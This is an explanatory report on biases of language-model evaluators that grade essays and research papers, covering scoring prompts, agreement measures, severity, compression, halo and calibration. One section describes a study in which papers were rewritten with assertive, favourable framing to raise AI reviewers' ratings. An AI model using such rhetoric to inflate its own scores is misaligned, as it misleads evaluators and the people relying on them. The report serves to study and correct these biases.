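# Biases of language-model evaluators when grading long-form written answers

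## How does a language model grade an essay, and when is a preference a bias?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large collections of text to respond to instructions in ordinary prose. It serves as an evaluator, also called a judge, when someone asks it to mark a piece of writing or say which of two pieces is better. Automatic essay scoring is older than language models. Project Essay Grade dates from the 1960s, and the early programs that followed it mostly computed a mark from features their designers had picked by hand, such as essay length and variety of vocabulary. They also needed essays that humans had already marked. A language model can work without them. A teacher can paste in the essay and the marking criteria and get a mark back.

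Schools already use such evaluators. No More Marking, a company that has assessed writing for more than 2,000 schools in England and Wales, combines human and AI judges' decisions. New Zealand's qualifications authority used an automated marking model for its national Literacy Writing standard in May 2026, with human markers checking results, especially near the pass mark (NZQA, *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*). Outside schools, models help review research papers and grade other models' answers on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems. They are also used in training, where a model learns to write whatever the evaluator scores highly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that a judge's biases then pass unnoticed into the models that learn from it.

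### From prompt to score

A complete grading prompt can be short. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt given to six GPT and Llama models. It first tells the model that it is an essay grading assistant and what range of scores it may use. It then gives the question the students answered, the rubric (the written criteria and scale), an instruction to assign the score that best reflects the essay's quality, and the essay itself. It ends with a template for the reply, which has a score followed by a short explanation that refers to the criteria.

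One task comes from ASAP, a public collection of American school essays. Students wrote a letter to a local newspaper about the effects of computers on people, and the letters were scored from 1 to 6. A letter scoring 1 offers minimal support and few or vague details. A 4 has adequately elaborated reasons and satisfactory organisation. A 6 requires fully elaborated reasons with specific details, strong organisation, and fluent prose with "sophisticated transitional language". Under this rubric, wording is part of a letter's quality.

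A model's written explanation can match its score without being the cause of it. Mathew and colleagues counted praise and criticism in the models' comments and found that essays with higher scores generally got more praise and essays with lower scores more criticism. But in this template the score comes first, and a language model writes its reply from left to right, so unless it reasons before replying, it produces the score before any of the explanation.

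An examiner has many choices to make when writing the prompt. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested 27 versions of one prompt on psychology assignments from three British universities, with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as markers. Some versions contained the university's full rubric, some a one-line description of each grade band, and some no rubric. Some gave the distribution of earlier marks (at Nottingham, about 9% Firsts and 50% upper seconds). The versions also differed in whether they told the model to give a mark directly, judge each criterion and then combine the judgements, or settle on a degree class and then choose a mark within it. The model marked each assignment in a separate call with no memory of the previous one, whereas a human marker can be affected by the script they have just read.

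### Scoring formats

All of this is direct scoring, in which the evaluator rates one text at a time on a scale. In pairwise comparison, the evaluator chooses the better of two texts, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each text a quality. If two texts have qualities *a* and *b*, the probability that the evaluator prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). If the evaluator prefers one essay to another three times in four, their qualities differ by ln 3, or about 1.1 units.

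No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* says that AI is better at comparative than at absolute judgement. The company sells comparative judgement, but there is a plausible reason for the claim. A judge that only has to choose the better of two essays doesn't need to know what a 6 looks like, and can't award 6s too generously.

Pairwise comparison has its own problems. One is that the order of the two texts can affect the decision. No More Marking had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, make 398 comparisons among 48 stories by ten-year-olds, then reversed the order of the stories in each pair. The reversal changed 23% of the decisions. Human judges on the company's platform chose the left-hand script in 51% of some 37 million decisions, which is a different measure but suggests a much weaker effect of position. These were children's stories and the model is now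 old, so the figure illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about essays or current judges. Small preferences can also matter more in pairwise comparison, because one that would move a direct score by a tenth of a point can decide a close pair.

An essay can also be given one score or several. Holistic scoring gives a single overall mark, as with the newspaper letters, while analytic scoring gives a mark for each of several traits. In another ASAP task, a story about patience, markers give 0 to 3 points each for ideas, organisation, style and conventions (grammar, spelling, punctuation), for a total out of 12. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) uses a holistically scored collection alongside ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English scored on six traits, from cohesion to grammar.

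Separate trait scores are useful only if the grader judges each trait on its own. Halo occurs when a grader's overall impression affects the scores for individual traits. For example, a marker who admires an essay's argument might give its spelling a higher score than the spelling alone would have earned. Halo is hard to detect because trait scores should correlate to some extent, since people who organise well often spell well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) therefore counts as halo only the correlation that remains after a statistical model has accounted for the writer's ability, the difficulty of each trait and the strictness of the grader. Prompt design also matters, since a judge can score all the traits in a single reply or each in a separate call.

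### When a preference is a bias

Xu and colleagues give a formal definition of scoring bias. Let s(x) be the score of an answer x, and let T be a change that preserves the factual content and logical structure of the answer. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

that is, the change makes no difference to the score on average. Any difference between the two sides is the score shift.

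One test counts a grader as biased if its score changes when an edit leaves the answer's facts and logic unchanged. This test is sensible for answers to factual questions but too broad for essays, because it would label every teacher who takes off marks for grammar as biased. Correcting an essay's verbs doesn't change its facts or logic, but in a writing class it should raise the grade.

Specialists in testing avoid the difficulty by starting from the construct, meaning the quality a test is meant to measure. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, note that sophisticated writing is often part of the construct in a test of language proficiency, but not in their own test, which asks students how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. On this view, an evaluator is biased when a feature outside the construct changes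 the score.

A student could make the same claim about rent control in two versions of an economics essay. In the first, the student writes that when the law holds rents below the level that landlords and tenants would otherwise agree on, more people want flats than there are flats to let. In the second, the student writes that a binding price ceiling generates excess demand in the rental market. If the grade is meant to measure understanding of economics and the evaluator gives the second version a higher grade, the evaluator is biased toward jargon.

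If an essay for a writing class is full of subject-verb agreement errors, an evaluator should prefer a version with those errors corrected, since it is judging the writing. The same preference would be a bias in grading the economics essay, as long as the errors did not obscure the argument.

An economics teacher may reasonably object that using the terms of the subject is part of knowing it. If the rubric gives marks for terminology, the preference for "excess demand" is not a bias. Whether the preference is a bias depends on what the examiners wanted to measure, so nobody can tell from the scores alone.

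Real rubrics also mix the two kinds of quality. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, the criteria at all three universities covered style, structure and presentation as well as sources and argument. The question is then whether the grader gives each kind the weight that the rubric assigns. In the rubric for the story about patience, conventions such as spelling carry 3 of the 12 points. If correcting a story's spelling raises its total by five points, at least two of those points came from traits that do not cover spelling.

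Researchers also use "bias" in other senses. Kucia and colleagues use it to mean the average difference between the model's scores and human scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), it means the change in the same answer's score when the judge's prompt changes, for instance when the order of the rubric is reversed. Both are worth measuring, but neither shows whether the judge gives higher scores for jargon.

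### Matched versions

Comparing the average scores of essays with a lot of jargon and essays with little does not show whether the jargon itself affects the score. Students who use technical terms confidently have often understood more economics, so their essays would score higher even under an evaluator that ignored vocabulary. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about reward models, the scoring models that developers use in training. If the negative texts in a collection also have more typing errors, comparing them with the positive texts measures the combined effect of negativity and typing errors.

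Measuring how a feature shifts the score requires two versions of the same text that differ only in that feature. The score shift is the average, over many such pairs, of the score with the feature minus the score without it. The easiest way to make a pair is to add a label and leave the answer unchanged. Xu and colleagues, for example, put "GPT-4:" in front of one copy of an answer and "GPT-2:" in front of another. Vocabulary and tone are part of the prose, so testing them requires rewriting the answer, now usually with another language model.

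This method is weak because a rewrite may change the content of an answer. In an example from Walsh and Ivan, a student proposed that the two leaders of a group project outline a rough timeline and then hold a short meeting to adjust it. GPT-5 mini rewrote the answer in the language of a small child, and the scoring system gave both versions 4.6 out of 5. The rewrite kept the proposals, but it said the meeting "lets people help" instead of allowing members "to feel involved". The meaning is slightly different, which might matter in a test of collaboration. Across 545 short responses, the simplest rewrites scored slightly lower on average than the originals (2.89 against 3.11), but they were also shorter (42 words against 54), so it is unclear how much of the drop came from simple wording and how much from lost content.

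One precaution is to check the rewrites. Xu and colleagues had people confirm that rewriting for length and tone did not change the answers' rated quality. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors too, whatever change they asked for, so comparing an original with its rewrite also measured the effect of those corrections. They therefore propose rewriting twice: they turn a positive text negative, then positive again, and compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typing errors, so the corrections don't affect the comparison.

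The effects of unwanted changes cancel only if the rewriter makes the same changes in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on the feature under study. Jargon could easily break the first condition. A model that makes a passage more technical may also improve the economics by adding a reason or qualification that it would not add when making the passage plainer.

### Agreement and severity

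Matched versions compare a judge with itself. To compare it with human markers, most studies of essay scoring report quadratically weighted kappa. Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two graders who favour the same few marks will often coincide by luck. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 model judges, agreement of 85% on a well-known set of chatbot answers corresponded to an ordinary kappa of only about .48. The weighted version also takes account of the size of each disagreement. The version that Corsi and colleagues use contains a constant that cancels out, and without it the formula is

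$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D}{D_0}, \qquad D = \sum_{m,n} (m-n)^2\,O_{mn}, \qquad D_0 = \sum_{m,n} (m-n)^2\,E_{mn}.$$

Here m and n are the positions of the two graders' marks on the scale, D is the average squared disagreement between the graders, and D₀ is the average expected by chance. O is the share of essays that got each combination of marks, and E is the share expected if each grader kept the same overall distribution of marks but assigned them at random. Because the formula squares the differences, a disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

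Suppose that human markers and two model judges grade four essays:

| Essay | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Judge A puts the essays in the same order as the human marks, with the same gaps between them, so its correlation with the human marks is 1. But each of its grades is two points above the human mark, so the squared disagreement is 4 for every essay. Pairing each human mark with each of the judge's marks at random would give an average squared disagreement of 6.5, so kappa is 1 − 4/6.5, or about .38.

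Judge B grades every essay one point too high or too low, and it swaps the order of neighbouring essays. Its correlation and its kappa (1 − 1/2.5) are both .60, so by kappa it is the better grader. But subtracting two points from each of Judge A's grades would make them perfect, while no such correction would fix Judge B's.

Judge A's error is in severity, a grader's general tendency to score lower or higher than a reference. It is lenient by two points. Correlation is unaffected by this error, and although kappa is lower, muddled rankings could equally have lowered it. The average of judge minus human scores does reveal the error, at +2 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B. Severity matters when marks have consequences. With a pass mark of 6, the human markers pass two of these essays and Judge A passes all four.

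No fixed kappa value counts as good enough, because human markers also disagree with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a benchmark that uses a model judge, compares the judge's kappa with the kappas for all ten pairs of its five human experts.

Severity is also different from bias as defined above. If Judge A adds two points to both the plain and the technical essay on rent control, the score shift between the matched versions is zero, so it has no bias toward jargon, however generous it is. A judge whose average mark equals the human average can still have a strong bias toward jargon if it overmarks the technical essays by as much as it undermarks the plain ones.

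## How closely do model grades match those of trained human markers?

A fair test compares a model's disagreement with a human marker to the disagreement between two human markers. ASAP, a collection of American school essays, allows this comparison because two trained raters scored each essay independently. Mathew and colleagues report a weighted kappa of .72 between the raters for both the letters about computers and the stories about patience. On the letters, which were scored from 1 to 6, the raters differed by about a third of a point on average.

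The raters disagree about individual essays but are almost equally strict. On each of the four sets of ASAP essays that Sunkavalli used, their average scores differ by at most 1% of the scale.

Human disagreement also limits how well a judge can appear to do. The raters' scores correlate at .72. If their errors are independent and equally large, a perfect judge would correlate at only √.72, or about .85, with either of them. This is higher than the raters' correlation with each other because a perfect judge adds no errors of its own.

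The six GPT and Llama models in the study by Mathew and colleagues had kappas far below the human figure, ranging from .01 for GPT-3.5 to .30 for Llama 3 on the two ASAP tasks. Newer models did not do consistently better, and GPT-5 mini reached only .14 on the letters. Adding two marked essays to the prompt as examples sometimes helped a little.

Some of these models ranked the essays better than their kappas suggest. Llama 4 Scout's scores for the letters had a kappa of .15 with the first rater's but a correlation of .47. On the six-point scale, they differed from the rater's by an average of almost two points. This large gap and the moderate correlation suggest that much of the disagreement came from a difference in how severely the model and the rater graded.

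More recent models did better on university essays, though not everywhere. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compares official marks for 761 psychology essays with a combined mark from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It comes from the project in which Corsi and colleagues tested their 27 prompts.

| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa |
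|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | .61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | .42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | .33 |

The Cambridge kappa is close to the level that OpRaise expects between two human markers, and the other two kappas are below it. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) gives a single headline figure, that AI matched the human degree class around half the time. A reader could not predict the Manchester result from that figure or from the Cambridge result. The universities differ in their students, assignments and marking habits, and the project could not determine which of these differences affected the results.

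### Compression

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. One academic had already marked each essay. The models, like the academics, gave marks out of 100 on seven criteria, and the researchers combined these into an overall mark using the module's weights. The title of Times Higher Education's article on the study, *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), is accurate for the average marks but misleading about the best essays.

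Each model graded essays under four conditions. In the first, it received only the essay and the rubric. In the second, it graded the essays one after another in the same chat. The other two conditions added examples of human marks, either alone or with the marker's feedback.

The academics' average was 66.1. Seven of the eight model averages were higher, although one was only 1.2 marks higher, which could be chance. GPT-5.1 had the lowest average, 3.6 marks below the academics', when it had only the essay and the rubric, and the highest, 7.3 marks above, when it marked the essays in one chat. Kay and colleagues suspect that its marks drifted upward during the chat, but they did not analyse the order of the marks.

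Differences on individual essays were much larger, ranging from 24 marks below the human overall mark to 21 above. The 40-mark gap that Times Higher Education mentions was on a single criterion, organisation.

Language models gave weak essays higher marks than the academics did, and strong essays lower marks. According to the researchers' statistical model, an essay that the academic marked at 50 would get about 66 from a language model, and an essay marked at 80 would get about 67. OpRaise found this narrowing of the range of marks, called compression, in every model at all three universities. On its measure, where 1 means a judge preserves the full spread of human marks, the results ranged from .47 to .82.

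Errors in the human marks cause some of this apparent compression. An essay marked at 50 may be a poor essay marked fairly or a better one marked harshly, so a perfect judge would on average give such essays somewhat more than 50. If the bioscience markers were as consistent as the ASAP raters, a perfect judge with the same overall average would give about 54.5 on average to the essays marked at 50 and 76 to those marked at 80. Marking error of that size would explain less than a third of the gap that Kay and colleagues found. It would explain more if university markers are less consistent than trained ASAP raters, which they may be, but this can't be checked because each essay had only one marker.

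Two raters scored each ASAP essay, so Sunkavalli could check whether errors in the human scores explained the compression by grouping essays by the first rater's score and comparing the judges with the second rater, whose errors were unrelated to the grouping. All 11 judges still compressed the scores for the letters and the patience stories. There was no compression on another set, and on a set of long narratives most judges spread the scores out instead.

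### What the models respond to

Mathew and colleagues read the essays on which models and humans disagreed most. Many of those with low human scores were readable but short, with little support for their claims. The models tended to score these slightly higher than the raters did, often commenting that the essay addressed the question. Many essays with top human scores had small errors in spelling, punctuation or capitalisation. The models mentioned these errors in their comments and gave the essays lower scores than the raters did.

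The researchers think human markers care more about how far a writer develops an argument, while models apply the criteria more literally. In their view, a model gives a lot of credit for a readable answer to the question and takes off too much for errors that are easy to spot.

It is plausible that model judges overrate short essays and penalize grammatical errors more than human markers do, but the evidence is weak. Short essays mostly had low human scores, so a judge that avoided low scores would overrate them even if length had no effect on its grades. A grammar checker found at least one error in every essay with the top human score, so there were no error-free essays of the same standard for comparison. Grading two copies of each essay, one with the errors corrected, would settle whether the errors affect the model's grades.

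OpRaise's models, by contrast, gave somewhat higher marks to longer essays and to those with more complex sentences and more varied vocabulary. This is compatible with the ASAP finding because the human markers differed too. Human scores on the ASAP letters rise steeply with length, whereas human marks on the psychology essays had almost no relationship with length or the other features. A model that gives moderate credit for length would therefore mark short essays too high relative to the ASAP raters, and long essays too high relative to the psychology lecturers.

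### Severity

Kay and colleagues found that most models graded generously, but Sunkavalli's audit of August 2026 found that most graded harshly. The pre-registered audit covered 2,377 essays: 1,400 English essays from ASAP and 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. The 12 judges were six Claude models, three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3-32B. Each judge scored every essay three times, except that Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable before it could score the English essays. Including additional checks, the audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

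ENEM essays receive up to 200 points for each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. The other ten models also scored below the human marks, but by less than Sonnet 4.6. Despite these differences, every model's correlation with the human marks was between .47 and .56. Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of .53 and Llama 3.3 had .50, so anyone choosing between them by correlation alone would have picked Sonnet 4.6 without knowing that it was the harsher grader.

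The ENEM marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, with no record of who marked each one. This makes it uncertain how harsh any model judge was in absolute terms, but it does not affect the spread between judges. The ASAP essays have a better human benchmark, and every judge was harsher than the human raters on every ASAP set. The most and least severe judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two raters differed by 1% or less. Eleven judges will naturally have a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which account for the different group sizes. The judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

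A judge's severity also depends on the prompt. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order from harsh to lenient (a rank correlation of .89), but rewording the English one changed the order considerably (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five made some judges harsher and others more lenient. All the judges were limited to 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, too few to reason at length before scoring. Judges that reason at length might behave differently.

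A pass mark can turn differences in severity into very large differences in outcome. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 4 on the ASAP letters and treated the second human rater's scores as correct. The first rater wrongly failed 4% of all the essays, while the median model judge wrongly failed 66%.

### New versions and repeated calls

The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays, each pair from the same company. In all five, the newer model graded more or less harshly than the older one. Schools that use the same company's model from one year to the next may wrongly assume that the grading standard has stayed the same.

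| Change of model | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

To rule out chance, Sunkavalli repeatedly reversed the signs of randomly chosen score differences and recorded the largest average shift this produced. All five real shifts were larger than chance would plausibly produce. They went in different directions, and even two successive Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite ways. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups, its scores would fall by 133 points.

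Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with human marks stays the same. The prediction failed because kappa, the measure of agreement, changed detectably in four of the five pairs. The result for the fifth was inconclusive.

Averaging several calls to the same model does not correct its severity. A judge's score can be modelled as q + b + e, where q is the essay's true quality, b is the judge's severity and e is a random error that differs from call to call. Averaging k calls divides the variance of e by k but leaves b unchanged. Random error was already small, since nine of the 12 judges passed the audit's threshold for consistent scores with a single call and the other three needed two. But even the best judge, averaged over three calls, had larger errors than a second human rater on three of the four ASAP sets. On the letters, its typical error was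 0.85 points, against 0.63 between the human raters. On the long narratives, its error was slightly smaller than that between the human raters.

OpRaise also found that some models marked very consistently. When 100 essays were marked again over five days, Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time. It also showed the project's strongest compression of marks, on the Cambridge essays.

Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting for severity would change which judges had the highest kappas. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of only .029, and chance alone could produce a difference of up to about .107. The test was too conservative to detect small effects, so severity may still have a minor influence on such rankings.

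### Halo

The audit's finding on halo reversed during the study. The planned comparison suggested that models have more halo than people, since the leftover correlation that Sunkavalli counts as halo averaged .26 for the judges on the ENEM essays and .15 for human raters on two ASAP sets. But it compared judges scoring Portuguese competencies with humans scoring English traits.

Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same traits of the same ASAP essays as the human raters. On the patience stories, the median judge had a halo of .19, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human raters. On the long narratives, the median judge had a halo of .37, compared with .53 and .59 for the humans. No judge showed more halo than the higher of the two human raters on either set.

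The human values also changed, from between .00 and .26 when the statistical model included only humans to between .36 and .59 for the same raters when it included the judges. The measure is too unstable to show that people have more halo than models, and Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. The second comparison was also unplanned, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that it might never have happened if the first had come out differently.

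### Remedies

Since severity is a fairly regular error, schools can correct much of it. They can use a sample of human-marked essays to calculate the difference between the judge's average and the human average, then adjust all later scores by that amount. In the audit, doing this with 100 ENEM essays reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160, and using just ten essays reduced it to 167. Stretching the scores as well as shifting them reduced it to 154, but this further gain was too small to be sure of.

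Calibration helped most at the pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges, wrongly failed 56% of all ENEM essays before calibration and 10% after. However, wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. Calibration added the same number of points to every score, which doesn't correct ranking errors or compression.

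A correction also applies only to the model and rubric it was calculated for. Sunkavalli suggests detecting a change of model by having both versions score the same small set of essays. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts in the table, but the 19-point shift between the Opus models required about 100. Recalibrating the new version on 100 essays removed almost all of the false 133-point fall.

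Asking for each trait's score in a separate call can reduce halo. In a test with six cheaper judges and 125 ENEM essays, this cut median halo from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. It requires five calls per essay instead of one. Sunkavalli did not pre-register any of the tests of remedies, so they are weaker evidence than the results on severity.

### How a biased judge can agree with human markers

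Agreement can be high even when a grader is measuring the wrong thing. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), two directors of No More Marking, give the example of a ten-word spelling test in *The black box of AI assessment*. Different markers would agree on the scores, but the scores would be a poor measure of how well the pupils write.

Agreement can also stay high when a judge measures mostly the right thing but has a large bias. Suppose that the true quality of a set of essays has a standard deviation of 8 marks, and that two human markers correlate at .72. A judge is as consistent as they are, except that it adds 8 marks to any essay full of jargon. One essay in ten is full of jargon, regardless of its quality. The variance of true quality is 64, the variance of a human marker's scores is 64/.72, or 88.9, and the jargon bonus adds 64 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.8, to the variance of the judge's scores.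 The judge's correlation with a human marker is then

$$\frac{64}{\sqrt{88.9 \times 94.7}} \approx .70.$$

The correlation between model and human grades has fallen from .72 to .70, a change too small for a study of 50 essays to detect. But each student who writes in jargon gains 8 marks, and most British degree classes span 10.

A model's bonus for jargon can raise its correlation with human grades if the better students use more jargon. Length could have the same effect on the ASAP letters, where longer essays tend to have higher human scores. A program that only counted words would agree with the raters to some extent, even though it ignored the argument, until students learned to pad their essays.

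Agreement between models does not guarantee that their marks are accurate. In OpRaise's study, every pair of models had a kappa above .74, which was higher than the kappa between the models' combined mark and the human marks at any of the three universities. But all the models used a narrower range of marks than the human markers, so a university that used one model to check another would often find that both gave an excellent essay the same low mark.

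## Do evaluators reward specialist vocabulary and confident claims?

A language model can agree with human markers and still give higher marks for jargon or confidence. Comparing versions of the same text that differ only in how they are written can reveal this bias. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such versions of 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that AI reviewers respond far more to confident framing than to difficult words.

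### Rewriting 120 research papers

The researchers chose 20 papers from each of six ranges of human rating, so the sample included both weak and strong submissions. After removing the authors' names and affiliations, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrite every paper in full. Each rewrite changed one of six features in one of two directions. For example, one version made a paper's claims of novelty more assertive, and another made them more cautious. This produced 2,880 rewritten papers.

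Five models reviewed the originals and the rewrites under both a standard review prompt and a strict one: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The study collected 42,396 usable reviews and cost about $29,000. Both totals include some further rewrites that changed all six features together.

Reviewers had to choose an overall rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 is just below the standard for acceptance and 6 just above it. The step from 5 to 6 is worth one point and every other step two. An average shift of 0.3 could therefore come from 15% to 30% of the ratings moving by a single step. These are the average shifts from the original paper's rating, across both rewriters, all five reviewers and both prompts:

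| Feature | First direction | Shift | Opposite direction | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Favourable, prominent results | +0.29 | Cautious account of results | −0.30 |
| Novelty stance | Assertive claims | +0.19 | Cautious claims | −0.35 |
| Scope | Broad | +0.14 | Narrow | −0.29 |
| Contributions | Clearly signposted | +0.19 | Blended into the narrative | +0.05 |
| Technical register | Formal | +0.14 | Plain | +0.03 |
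| Vocabulary and syntax | Complex | +0.02 | Simple | +0.01 |

A model that rewrites a paper to change its tone may also tidy it, so comparing two opposite rewrites isolates the effect of tone better than comparing either one with the original. Rewrites that claimed novelty assertively scored 0.54 points higher than those that claimed it cautiously, and favourable framing of the evidence scored 0.59 points higher than cautious framing. Formal technical language scored only 0.11 points higher than plain technical language. Complex vocabulary and syntax scored 0.01 points higher than simple vocabulary and syntax, a difference indistinguishable from chance.

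These gaps are large enough to affect decisions. A paper with assertive claims was 12 percentage points more likely to get a rating of 6 or higher than the same paper with cautious claims. The difference was 13 points for evidence framing and 9 for scope.

Cautious wording lowered scores for novelty and scope more than confident wording raised them. An author who already writes assertively has little to gain from boasting more, but one who adds careful qualifications can lose a third of a point.

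### Was the content the same?

Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve each paper's methods, data, comparisons and findings, and to invent no results. A program then checked that citations, cross-references, equations, code, image files and the bibliography were intact. It sent papers that failed back to the model for repair, and the researchers discarded those the model could not fix. But the program could not check whether a reworded sentence kept its meaning. The researchers inspected the anonymised originals by hand but report no similar inspection of the rewrites.

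Some of the rewrites may have improved the papers. Under the instruction for favourable evidence framing, the model had to clarify which method, baseline and dataset each comparison involved. That helps readers, and a reviewer could fairly give credit for it, so part of the 0.59-point gap may be deserved.

Confidence raises a harder problem, because the strength of a claim is part of its content. "We show that the method works" and "our results suggest that the method may work" are different claims, even when the same experiment follows. If the experiment is conclusive, the first is more accurate. A good reviewer would therefore prefer whichever version better fits the evidence.

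When the researchers combined the results for each paper, the models preferred assertive claims to cautious ones for more than 100 of the 120 papers. They did so for papers that human reviewers had rated poorly as well as for those rated highly. It is unlikely that nearly all submissions to a competitive conference claim too little, so most of this preference is probably bias.

The reviewers' other scores support this reading. Each review also rated soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, so a reviewer who only found a paper better written could have raised its presentation score. Instead, the models mostly treated the change of wording as better science. Among papers first rated 6 under the strict prompt, favourable evidence framing scored higher than cautious framing by 0.35 points for soundness and 0.47 for contribution, but by only 0.06 for presentation.

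Chance variation between reviews explains little of the pattern. When GPT-5 mini reviewed the papers three times, averaging the three reviews changed none of the six gaps by more than 0.044 points. Chance does matter for another result in the study, where low original ratings tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall. A paper that gets an unluckily low first rating will usually score higher on a second review, regardless of any changes to its prose. The gap between opposite rewrites avoids this problem because both rewrites start from the same original rating.

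No people reviewed the rewritten papers, so the study cannot show whether AI reviewers are more susceptible to confident framing than human ones.

### Differences between reviewers

The averages conceal large differences. Under the standard prompt, the gaps for three of the features, averaged over the two rewriters, were:

| Reviewer | Assertive minus cautious claims | Formal minus plain register | Complex minus simple prose |
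|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

All five evaluators preferred assertive claims, but the preference was much weaker in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model from the same company. Claude Sonnet 5 may also prefer complex prose, though the average doesn't show it. It rated the complex version 0.23 points higher with one rewriter and 0.15 points higher with the other, but with 120 papers, these gaps could be partly due to chance.

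Sonnet 5 was also unusual in rating most rewrites lower than the originals, by 0.22 points on average under the standard prompt. A confident rewrite could therefore score higher than the cautious one but still lower than the original.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had little room to raise its ratings. Under the standard prompt it gave 104 of the 120 originals an 8 or higher, and the rubric reserves 10 for rare, exceptional papers. Confident framing raised its ratings only slightly, perhaps more because they were already near the top of the scale than because the model resists rhetoric.

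The strict prompt told reviewers not to reward polish, confident framing or strong claims without support from the evidence. It lowered the average rating of the rewritten papers by 1.36 points but did not reduce the reviewers' preference for confident claims. The average rating gap between assertive and cautious claims was 0.47 points under the standard prompt and 0.61 under the strict one.

Combining all six changes, such as making a paper more assertive, broad and formal, did not reliably raise its rating. Rewrites by Opus 4.8 raised ratings by 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one, while rewrites by GPT-5.5 raised them by only 0.02 and 0.05. A second round of rewriting by Opus 4.8 raised ratings a little further, and a third had almost no additional effect. Giving the rewriter a review of its draft worked no better than asking it to rewrite the paper again.

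A single combined rewrite produced the largest gain when Opus 4.8 was the writer and GPT-5 mini was the strict reviewer. Ratings rose by 0.83 points, and the share of papers rated 6 or higher rose by 20 percentage points.

### Hedged and confident short answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had already found a penalty for caution in short answers. It tested judges including GPT-4o on answers with epistemic markers, phrases that express how sure the writer is. Every judge tended to give answers with these phrases lower scores, especially when the phrases expressed doubt. The result for research papers, where caution lowers scores more than confidence raises them, fits this earlier pattern.

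More recent judges are hard to mislead with tone when they can recognise the right answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. The incorrect answer used phrases such as "It is definitively established that", while the correct one was worded as a possibility. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, chose it 92.4% and 92.8% of the time.

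These results do not contradict the findings on research papers. The test counts only cases in which the judge picks the wrong answer, and a modest preference for confidence would seldom outweigh the difference between true and false. Suppose a judge scores answers out of 10, gives true answers 9 and false ones 3, and adds half a point for a confident tone. It would always choose the true answer, but the half point would decide between two equally good answers, and most comparisons between essays are closer to that case.

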